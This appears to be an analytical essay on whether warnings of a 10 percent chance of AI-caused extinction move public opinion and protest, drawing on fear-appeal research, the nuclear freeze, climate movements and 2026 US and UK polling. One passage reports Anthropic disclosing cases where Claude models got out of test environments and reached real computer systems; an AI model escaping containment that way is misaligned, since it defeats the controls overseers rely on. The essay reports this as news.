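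### Knowing that an action works

Tannenbaum and colleagues grouped all efficacy statements together. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated statements that an action works from statements that the reader can take it. They analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and measured only intentions and behaviour.

Telling people that the action works was associated with an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 when the message left this out. The effect was about the same whether messages told people that they could do it (0.29) or not (0.31). These comparisons are mostly between different studies, whose messages also differed in other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of statement separately. The two reviews also share an author and many of the same studies, so they don't independently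 confirm each other.

If the result is right, the reassurance that seems to matter most is the hardest for campaigners against AI to give. Most people know they can sign a petition or walk through King's Cross with a placard, but they may doubt that doing so will stop a company from building superintelligence. This may be why the hopeful article in Johanna's experiment raised support for regulation at least as much as the frightening one did.

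People who doubt the remedy do not always respond with denial, however. In 17 comparisons, the frightening message cast doubt on the recommended action, for example by saying that condoms can fail, and the average effect was still positive, at 0.23. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Witte's critical point. But the result may not apply to protests against AI, because most people would expect a protest to offer much less protection than a condom that sometimes fails.

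### Why a vaccination is a weak guide to a protest

About 80 percent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed concerned health. A tetanus vaccination, for example, protects the person who gets it, whatever everybody else does. It takes one appointment, doctors know that it works, and no opponent with billions of dollars wants to prevent it. A protest against AI has none of these advantages and may have to be repeated for years.

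The few studies on other subjects give mixed results. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for environmental and social issues, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted changes in attitudes, found 0.24 for environmental and social issues. The two environmental and social estimates each come from little more than ten samples, so neither is precise. The lower one is closer to a measure of mobilisation because it excludes attitudes.

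Even in health research, there is little evidence on whether fear appeals change what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, and only one measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki used a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated. The other studies generally found favourable effects on outcomes such as attitudes and intentions.

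### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Climate change is a better comparison, because nobody can stop it alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 methods, proposed by researchers, of encouraging people to act on it, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They randomly assigned participants to one of the methods or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

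In one method, participants rated their emotions before and after reading a deliberately gloomy message that combined images with text about the consequences of climate change. According to the message, readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change, their support for nine policies and their willingness to share on social media a fact about meat and carbon emissions. Finally, they could get real trees planted by doing a tedious task. Each page had 60 numbers, and participants had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight, and participants could stop at any time.

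| Outcome | Gloomy message, compared with control | Best of the 11 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Less than +2.3% | Making climate change feel closer, +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Less than +2.6% on average | Writing a letter to a future generation, +2.6% |
| Willingness to share | +12.1% | The gloomy message |
| Trees planted | Fewer | None did better than the control group |

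By far the clearest benefit of the gloomy message was that it made readers more willing to share information, which was the easiest action. This was true even of people who did not generally believe in climate change. But readers also did less of the tedious work that would have helped. An organiser who judged messages by how often people shared them would have ranked this one first.

The drop in tree planting doesn't prove that gloom discourages people, because the methods that reduced planting also took the most time, and participants may have wanted to finish the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five methods increased planting, but the gloomy message was not among them, and some of the negative effects remained. They suggest that vivid descriptions of the consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile. They did not test this explanation, which is close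 to what Witte would predict.

The effect on support for climate policies also depended on people's prior belief in climate change. The gloomy message reduced support among those whose estimated belief was between very low and moderate. They were a minority, since average belief was about 86 out of 100. Belief that AI will cause extinction is much less common, so a larger share of the audience for an AI warning may resemble the group whose support fell. This is a guess, because doubts about climate change are tied to party loyalties in a way that doubts about AI may not be.

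A message about successful collective action did better on support for climate policies, which it increased among people with moderate to high belief in climate change. The message described problems people had solved together, such as damage to the ozone layer, and campaigns that had changed laws. This fits the evidence that people respond when they think an action can work.

Another method, like the AI slogan, appealed to expert opinion. It used a pie chart and the statement that 99 percent of expert climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming mainly because of human activity. After the adjustment for time, it was among the five methods that increased tree planting. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners who cite a survey of researchers. But a median estimate of 10 percent conveys that experts think extinction is unlikely and disagree about how unlikely, whereas 99 percent agreement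 conveys that the matter is settled.

In a linked study, the team asked academics and members of the public to predict the results among American participants. Neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting, and academics did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison, found that telling people their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both promote carbon footprint calculators.

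### Why anyone joins a protest

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people may do nothing even when they badly want a campaign to succeed. Everyone benefits if the campaign wins, including those who stayed at home, and one more participant hardly changes the chance of winning. A self-interested person therefore leaves the work to others, which economists call free riding.

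Suppose a million marchers could together persuade governments to halve a 10 percent risk of extinction, and that each contributes equally. Each marcher then reduces the risk by 5 percentage points divided by a million, or 1 in 20 million. Driving 100 miles to the march in the United States carries a risk of death of roughly 1 in 800,000, which is 25 times as large, so someone who cares only about their own survival would do better to stay at home.

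The calculation is completely different for someone who cares about everyone. A reduction of 1 in 20 million, multiplied by 8 billion people, is 400 expected lives saved by one afternoon's march. If the original risk were 1 percent instead of 10, the figure would be 40, which is still an excellent reason to go. The selfish person stays at home in both cases and the altruist marches in both, so raising the stated risk from 1 to 10 percent changes neither decision. (Real campaigns don't progress in a million equal steps, but nobody knows in advance which marcher will make the difference.)

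Olson thought large groups overcome free riding by offering members something non-members don't get, such as insurance or the respect of their friends. This helps explain why personal contact is so important in recruitment. But people also join protests that offer them very little, so psychologists have looked for other reasons.

In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 results on three reasons people take part in collective action. People were more likely to take part if they saw an injustice, identified with the group affected, or believed that the group could succeed by acting together. Each factor had a moderate effect. Anger about an injustice mattered more than a detached judgment that it was unfair, and identifying with a movement mattered more than belonging to a disadvantaged group. Many of the studies measured intentions, so they may overstate how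 well these factors predict whether people take part.

A bare probability contains none of the three. Listeners can't tell from it who is imposing the risk, so it lacks the grievance that made people more eager to act against nuclear waste than against radon in the experiments Sunstein describes.

The 10 percent figure also doesn't give people a group to identify with. Extinction threatens all humans, including the staff of the AI companies, and people rarely think of themselves as members of humanity when deciding whether to join a campaign. A campaign has to create a narrower shared identity, such as that of parents, artists or residents of a town.

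A 10 percent estimate could strengthen or weaken group efficacy, the belief that people can succeed by acting together. It implies that humanity will probably survive, which makes the situation seem less hopeless than "everyone dies". But people can't tell from the estimate whether a protest would reduce the risk. If a campaigner said that an international treaty could lower the risk from 10 to 1 percent, listeners would at least know what they were being asked to achieve, though the campaigner would need evidence for the 1 percent figure.

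### The nuclear freeze

On 12 June 1982, between 700,000 and a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. It was the largest political demonstration in American history at the time, and more than 2,000 times the size of the London march against AI in February 2026. The protesters opposed a nuclear war that had not happened, which shows that future danger can mobilise a mass public.

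The campaign began in 1980, when the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters first took the proposal to local ballots, and in November 1980 it won in 59 of 62 communities in western Massachusetts. In the autumn of 1982 it won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, losing only in Arizona. The result was close in California, where 52 percent voted in favour.

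The danger alone doesn't explain the timing, because both countries had had enough weapons to destroy each other for decades. By the early 1980s relations had deteriorated, and President Ronald Reagan was expanding the American arsenal. Some of his officials also talked about surviving a nuclear war. One of them, Thomas K. Jones, told the journalist Robert Scheer that people could dig a hole, cover it with doors and pile earth on top. All three of van Zomeren's factors were present. Remarks like Jones's gave the public someone to be angry with, the freeze gave them a demand anyone could understand and a local vote they could win, and churches and doctors' groups gave them people to campaign with.

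The movement also had its own argument about extinction. In *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 bestseller, Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war might end the human species. He admitted that nobody could be sure of this, but he thought the stakes were infinite and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so even a small chance was intolerable. The 10 percent slogan relies on the same reasoning, but Schell gave no number. The best-known measure of nuclear danger at the time, the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, stood at four minutes to midnight and did not give a probability either.

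Someone who doubts that abstract dangers mobilise people can reply that nuclear war was not abstract. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities within living memory, and survivors of Hiroshima had described what happened to them, whereas AI has caused no comparable disaster. People across Europe also remembered conventional bombing, and the missiles they opposed were due to arrive at particular bases on particular dates.

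This is a good reply, and it limits how much we can infer about AI from the freeze. But the memory of Hiroshima doesn't fully explain the movement. Many of the marchers were born after 1945 and knew about Hiroshima only from books, films and other people. The memory was also just as available in the early 1970s, when there was no comparable movement. It probably made the danger believable, while political events made it urgent. An incident such as the attack on Hugging Face could help make the danger from AI believable without killing anyone, but it is a far smaller precedent for extinction than Hiroshima was for nuclear war.

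The freeze also shows the limits of public support. Around 70 percent of Americans backed it in polls, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate did not. In 1984 the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze, while Reagan opposed it and won 49 of the 50 states. Millions of people who agreed with the movement evidently cared more about something else when they voted.

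### "The Day After"

In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. It showed people vaporised in the blast and others dying slowly of radiation sickness. The film is a good test of whether a vivid picture of catastrophe is enough to mobilise the public.

William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled people before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their opinions. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also compared answers from before and after, and found limited effects that varied between viewers.

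These studies probably understate the film's influence. Newspapers and television had discussed it for weeks, so many people had heard its message before the first interview, and those who didn't watch heard about it afterwards. Most viewers also already believed that a nuclear war would be terrible, which left little room for change. Still, if fear were what the movement lacked, an audience of that size would probably have produced a visible rise in protest. The freeze campaign never matched the New York march, which had taken place 17 months before the film.

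The film may have affected Reagan more than other viewers. He saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He later signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the film contributed, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. But a frightening message can matter without prompting mass protests if it reaches someone with the power to act.

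### Extinction Rebellion and the school strikes

Extinction Rebellion, a British group founded in 2018, put extinction in its name and asked supporters to risk arrest. The same year, Greta Thunberg, then 15, began skipping school to protest outside Sweden's parliament. Within 13 months, her protest had grown into one of the largest in history.

| When | Protest | Approximate turnout, according to organisers |
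|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Extinction Rebellion blocks five London bridges | 6,000 |
| March 2019 | School strikes around the world | More than 1 million |
| 20 September 2019 | Climate strikes around the world | 4 million |
| April 2023 | Extinction Rebellion's four days at Westminster | More than 60,000 |

Even half these numbers would be impressive. Extinction Rebellion's supporters also sacrificed more than most marchers. In April 2019, police arrested more than 1,000 of them in London in under two weeks.

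Both movements warned mostly about the future, although climate change was no longer only a future danger. Thunberg began her strike after a summer of extreme heat and wildfires in Sweden. The movements therefore show that people will protest about harm that is mostly in the future, but not that they will protest before there is any sign of it.

Mattias Wahlström and colleagues surveyed participants in the March 2019 strikes in 13 European cities. Many of the young people had never demonstrated before, and friends and schoolmates had played a large part in bringing them to the protests. Participants commonly reported worry, frustration and anger, but were not generally hopeless. Thunberg's example had influenced many of the school students, but not all. A teenager who saw classmates walking out had a group to join and a reason to think others would turn up, which made free riding less tempting.

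Clare Saunders, Brian Doherty and Graeme Hayes studied Extinction Rebellion's protesters in 2019 through surveys and observations in court. Many defendants said they feared for their children's future and felt a duty to act, often after trying petitions and other legal methods. Defendants have reason to present their motives well. But fear for one's children is fear of a future harm, and it makes an enormous danger personal.

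Neither movement built its slogans around a probability, although climate scientists had published many. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that emissions would have to fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. The pathways behind this figure gave roughly even or better odds of staying near the limit. Protesters and journalists shortened the finding to "12 years to save the planet", which left out the odds. Extinction Rebellion demanded net zero emissions by 2025 and chose an hourglass as its symbol.

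A deadline gives people a date to act by, which a probability doesn't, but it distorts the science in its own way. Myles Allen, who helped write the report, warned protesters in 2019 that the planet would not suddenly collapse in 2030. Deadlines also expire, and Britain did not reach net zero in 2025. A campaign that keeps moving its final date risks sounding like a religious sect. Someone who warns of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade has the same problem, and will probably still be around to be criticised if nothing happens.

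Thunberg used a probability in her most famous speech, to the United Nations on 23 September 2019. She said that halving emissions in ten years would give only a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5 degrees. She used the figure to accuse the leaders in the room, arguing that those odds might be acceptable to them but not to the young people who would have to live with the consequences. The figure did not bring out the 4 million people in the September strikes, because they had marched three days earlier.

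## Public opinion and action after the September 2026 warnings

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. In his first post, which the Indian Express reproduces in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. In the thread that followed, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

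Coxon set a deadline but gave no probability. The 10 percent figure came the next day from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or how to make AI act as people intend. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes his reply, in which he confirmed that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, although he considered the risk from present models low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was his own view, not Anthropic's.

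Axios reported over 110 million views of Coxon's post within days, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* put the figure above 125 million. One person can view a post many times, so these figures don't measure how many people saw it. The post also contained no number. According to Axios, the warning became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it, but his reply combined an estimate with a senior employee's confirmation and an admission that the company had no solution.

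The deadlines were also easy to confuse. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, and Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon later told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told CNN that current models were not intelligent enough to cause extinction. Neither man claimed a 10 percent chance by 2030, but someone who followed the coverage might think one of them had.

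Coxon urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. He gave the public much less to do. One user quoted by The Indian Express complained that he had offered "zero solutions". That was unfair, but the thread lacked the kind of practical advice that makes fear appeals work better.

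### Alarm, blunder or marketing

Many people treated Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or a calculated attempt to make Anthropic's products sound powerful. Axios noted that the company was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Marketing is an unlikely motive for Coxon, who left after four months, because employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, according to Mint. That argument doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. But telling investors that the company may build something it can't control would be unlikely to help it sell shares.

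The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of American adults surveyed thought AI leaders who gave extinction warnings genuinely believed them, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September.

However, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. These results are compatible, since someone can believe that an executive fears his own product and still not trust him with it. This combination may help campaigners, because people who think the companies are sincere but untrustworthy have a reason to want outside control.

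Some critics objected to the number itself. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Gold (2026) argues that people without technical training hear "10%" from a head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction. Gold also recommends a response by Bryan Cantrill, who considers it irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear.

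Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but such a qualification is easily lost. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Straits Times report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, describes him as saying that "there was a more than 10 per cent chance". Gold's criticism is strongest against that version. It is weaker against the news that people who build AI are frightened, which would be true and alarming even if Hubinger had given no figure.

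### Five ways to ask about extinction

Pollsters asked Americans about extinction before and after the warnings, but mostly worded their questions differently. In 2023 YouGov asked more than 20,000 adults how concerned they were about extinction, and Rethink Priorities (2023) asked how likely it was. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll for the magazine The Argument from about three months before Coxon resigned. *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* (Al-Ahed News) gives the dates and sample of the Quinnipiac poll.

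| Poll | Interviews | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities | 14 April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
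| Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24 to 27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, while Public First asked how large the risk was, so the increase from 27 to 63 percent in this table does not show that belief in the danger jumped over the summer. A person who accepts Hubinger's estimate could consistently call extinction unlikely and the risk significant, as most people would if a surgeon gave them a 10 percent chance of dying in an operation.

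The measured effect of the 10 percent claim depends on what a poll asks. If everyone in the country came to believe the claim overnight, fewer people would call extinction likely, because 10 percent isn't likely, but more would probably see at least a moderate risk. A pollster who asked only about likelihood would conclude that the warning had reassured people.

The two results on concern, 46 percent in 2023 and 73 percent in September 2026, also come from different questions. People are more likely to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end of the human race. When YouGov repeated its own question in September 2026, concern had risen 19 points among liberals and fallen one point among conservatives, which suggests that wording explains much of the gap. If liberals, moderates and conservatives each made up a third of adults, a 27-point rise overall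 would require a 63-point rise among moderates, which is impossible because about half of them were already concerned in 2023.

Public First's figure of 63 percent includes 17 percent who thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that this share was the same among Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters. If the 17 percent meant their answer literally, they were far more pessimistic than Hubinger. A further 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, but nobody knows which of these words people would use for a 10 percent chance.

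### The questions pollsters repeated

Three pollsters asked the same question before and after the warnings. Only YouGov's question concerned extinction.

| Question | Earlier result | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% | −2 points |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% | +3 points |
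| Concern that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% | +19 points |
| Concern that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% | −1 point |

The Quinnipiac result is the most surprising, since the pollsters finished interviewing more than two weeks after Coxon's post. Given the margins of error in the two polls, the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that the share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI had already risen by 11 points in the year to March, when Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults. Most of the increase in that series therefore came before the 10 percent estimate reached a mass audience.

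People may still have taken the warning seriously. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, and a person can find a chatbot useful for writing emails while fearing what a later system might do. The results would reflect a general turn against AI but could easily miss a new fear of extinction.

Reuters and Ipsos asked about the impact on society, which is closer to the subject, and had results from only a month earlier for comparison. They interviewed 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September. Of these, 39 percent saw a negative impact, up 3 points from August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March. But if the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

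YouGov asked the right question about extinction, but its two results are more than three years apart. If concern among liberals rose steadily over that time, by about half a point a month, September's warnings contributed little to the rise. They may have contributed a lot if concern stayed flat until August and then jumped. A reading from July or August 2026 would help distinguish these possibilities.

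Party politics may account for the rise in concern among liberals but not conservatives. Between 18 and 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Trump dismissed warnings of extinction and opposed slowing AI development, which gave his supporters a reason to discount the warnings. Republicans may also have become warier of regulation since 2023, or liberals angrier at technology companies. Any of these would widen the gap between the parties even if everyone had heard the same estimate of extinction risk.

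### To pause, to slow down or to stop

Large majorities wanted more control over AI after the warnings, but support for stopping its development depended on the alternatives pollsters offered. Public First asked people whether AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or whether development should continue because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. Quinnipiac offered four positions, including slowing down. In Britain, the polling firm Opinium asked about a pause and a complete stop in a survey for the radio station LBC, which published the results in *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

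| Poll, all in September 2026 | Position | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, United States | Pause development | 48% |
| | Continue development | 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, United States | Slowing down would be good | 55% |
| | Slowing down would be bad | 13% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, United States | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| | Slow down | 47% |
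| Opinium, United Kingdom | Pause the most powerful AI until there are stronger safeguards | 37% |
| | Stop development altogether | 18% |

About half of Americans chose a pause when the only alternative was to carry on. When Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, only 30 percent wanted a halt, even a temporary one. The options differed in other ways too, but many people who say they want a pause would probably accept a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

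Public First's phrase "good enough" also means that someone who sees no need for better chatbots than today's could choose the pause without worrying about extinction. The 48 percent therefore does not measure how many people the warnings persuaded.

People who voted for neither Trump nor Harris seem to have been the least decided. Twenty-two percent of all respondents had no opinion on a pause, compared with 16 percent of Trump voters and 13 percent of Harris voters, so the share among everyone else must have been above 22 percent. Many presumably didn't vote at all. They are the easiest group for a campaign to persuade, since they have no firm view to give up, but probably among the hardest to get to a protest or a polling station.

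Opinion on a pause was similar in other countries. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that Public First asked the same questions on the same days in the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, with more than 2,000 people in each. Between 45 and 51 percent supported a pause in each of the six countries, including the United States. Americans were more likely to think the destruction of humanity almost certain, at 17 percent compared with an average of 12 percent across the six countries. American disputes about Trump or local data centres can't account for the similar support for a pause in Germany or Spain. The warnings might, because they made news around the world, but so might an existing general unease about AI.

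Support was higher still for measures short of a halt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent did not. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent considered safe development more important than staying ahead of other countries, and 23 percent preferred to stay ahead. When Public First asked a harsher version of that question, nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

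Americans worried about losing control of AI, but they still had older worries about its effect on workers and its misuse by people. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. Even after weeks of coverage, the public was more worried about misuse than about Hubinger's warning that superintelligence could slip out of human control.

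### Where AI ranked among other problems

The Argument's poll gives the clearest evidence that believing AI will probably cause extinction is not enough to make it a priority for voters. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 27 percent thought AI would probably cause extinction, and that 25 percent of all voters thought so but did not rank AI as important. That leaves about 2 percent who thought so and ranked AI in their top two.

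People who thought AI would probably end humanity were barely more likely than everyone else to call it a top issue. About 7 percent of them did (2 out of 27), compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). These shares come from rounded figures, so the real gap could be somewhat larger or could vanish.

Some of them may have answered the extinction question carelessly, or assumed that extinction was centuries away. Others may have thought nobody could prevent it. The poll can't distinguish these explanations, but each implies a different response. A deadline like Hubinger's might move people who thought the danger was remote, but it would not move those who thought it was unavoidable.

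Voters answered this question in early June, so their answers provide a baseline for measuring how the warnings affected the salience of AI. Repeating the question with a sample of the same size would probably be enough to detect a rise from 6 to 8 percent. The September polls measured what people thought about AI, but not how they ranked it against prices or health care.

Americans elect a new Congress on 3 November 2026, and the Los Angeles Times reports that data centres have become prominent in major races. Data centres were already prominent in March, when 65 percent of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity prices, water and noise. Voters would have had good reasons to support candidates who oppose data centres even if Hubinger had never posted, though campaigners against extinction will be tempted to claim the result if those candidates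 do well.

Voters who do care about extinction may also find it hard to vote on that concern if they can't tell which candidate would slow AI down. Few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times, although 67 percent disapprove of Trump's record on it. Meanwhile, Birnbaum reports that AI billionaires, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, have spent tens of millions of dollars on electing friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation.

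### What people did

The best evidence that the warnings changed behaviour comes from Britain. In Opinium's survey for LBC, almost one in four adults, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity. Of all the adults who reported a change, the vast majority had cut back rather than stopped.

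If true, this would be remarkable, since millions of people would have changed a habit within weeks. But people are bad at explaining their own behaviour. Someone who got bored with a chatbot over the summer might cite the warnings as a more respectable reason, especially if the question mentions them. Usage records would be better evidence, particularly if they showed a fall in the days after 9 September and no similar fall in earlier Septembers.

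Using AI less is also a strange response to the danger Hubinger described. Unlike refusing to board a dangerous plane, it doesn't protect the person who does it. A large boycott could reduce the companies' revenue, but one person cutting down in private does little more than relieve a bad conscience. People who cut down may, however, be willing to do something more useful if asked.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, and then said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Distrust of government probably reinforces this sense of powerlessness, since people who expect the government to fail on AI have little reason to write to their representative. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government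 will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May poll in which two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI.

Politicians had begun to act before the warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence in early September, and a pollster published results on his bill with Representative Greg Casar one day after Coxon's post. The bill must have been drafted earlier, so the warnings can't have caused it, though they may have helped it gain attention. Axios reported that Sanders was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" the following week, and Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, also called for federal action. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, so a quick law was unlikely even if many people called their representatives.

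Leaders elsewhere also responded, and they did not need a mass movement to do so. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced talks with leading AI companies and work with other countries on testing models. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that cooperation on AI would be central when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

To judge whether the warnings increased protest turnout, organisers would need to account for the growth they already expected. If PauseAI UK's attendance keeps doubling every seven months, a march like the one in London in February should draw about 600 people at the end of September, even if Coxon and Hubinger's warnings had no effect. Only a turnout well above that would be evidence of an effect. Daily sign-ups, donations and messages to Congress would be more informative than a single march, because campaign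 groups can compare the days before 8 September with the days after.

### Separating the number from everything around it

The 10 percent estimate reached the public during a summer of alarming news about AI, including the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. The companies' leaders then added to the alarm.

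| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Anthropic discloses the three cases |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the present pace of progress may continue into AI that improves itself |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Hubinger gives his estimate |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes an essay calling for slower development |
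| 13 September | Public First starts interviewing |

By the time Public First started polling, Americans could have heard about a resignation, a 10 percent estimate of extinction risk and a chief executive's call for restraint, all within five days. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The story had therefore reached people, but the pollsters asked about the companies' demands, not the 10 percent estimate. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

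These causes also overlap. Coxon used the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the danger was real, so the incident was part of his message. The Blaze states, without giving evidence, that the warnings prompted Amodei's essay. If so, a researcher who subtracted the essay's influence would also remove some of the warnings' own effect. If Amodei had planned the essay for months, it would be a separate cause.

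Daily polling would solve part of the problem. By interviewing 1,560 people every day that week, enough to detect a 5-point change between any two days, a pollster could have ruled out the essay published on 12 September as the cause of a rise on the 10th and 11th. Daily polling would be much less useful for separating the effects of Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, because they appeared a day apart and many people would have read about both in the same article.

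Researchers could test the effect of each factor separately by giving people short news reports that include or omit the estimate, name Hubinger or Geoffrey Hinton as the source, and describe or omit a hacking incident. This would require eight versions. Hinton is a good choice because he no longer works for an AI company and considers a similar estimate reasonable, so the reports could be truthful.

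This design needs relatively few people because each participant helps to answer all three questions. Half of the sample reads the estimate and half does not, whatever else their report contains. With 3,120 people, or 390 per version, the researchers could detect a 5-point effect of the estimate, the source or the incident on support for a pause. To test whether the estimate works better when it comes from an Anthropic employee, they would have to compare its effect in the half of the sample given that source with its effect in the other half. Detecting a 5-point difference between those effects takes four times as many people, or 12,480.

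The experiment could not reproduce a week in which everyone talks about the same warning, and it would now include many people who had already read Hubinger's words. Pollsters could help by asking people what they remember about the September warnings before mentioning any details. If most of those whose concern rose remember the resignation or the hacking but not the 10 percent figure, the figure probably did little to raise their concern. People who remember the figure would also tend to follow the news more closely, so pollsters should re-interview people who answered questions about AI before September and measure how much each person's views have changed.

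To test whether data centre plans influence concern about extinction, researchers could compare how that concern changed in towns where a company plans to build one and in similar towns without such plans. If concern rose equally in both, anger over a local building site is unlikely to be the reason. If it rose mainly where people were already opposing a data centre, the warnings may have given an existing movement another argument.
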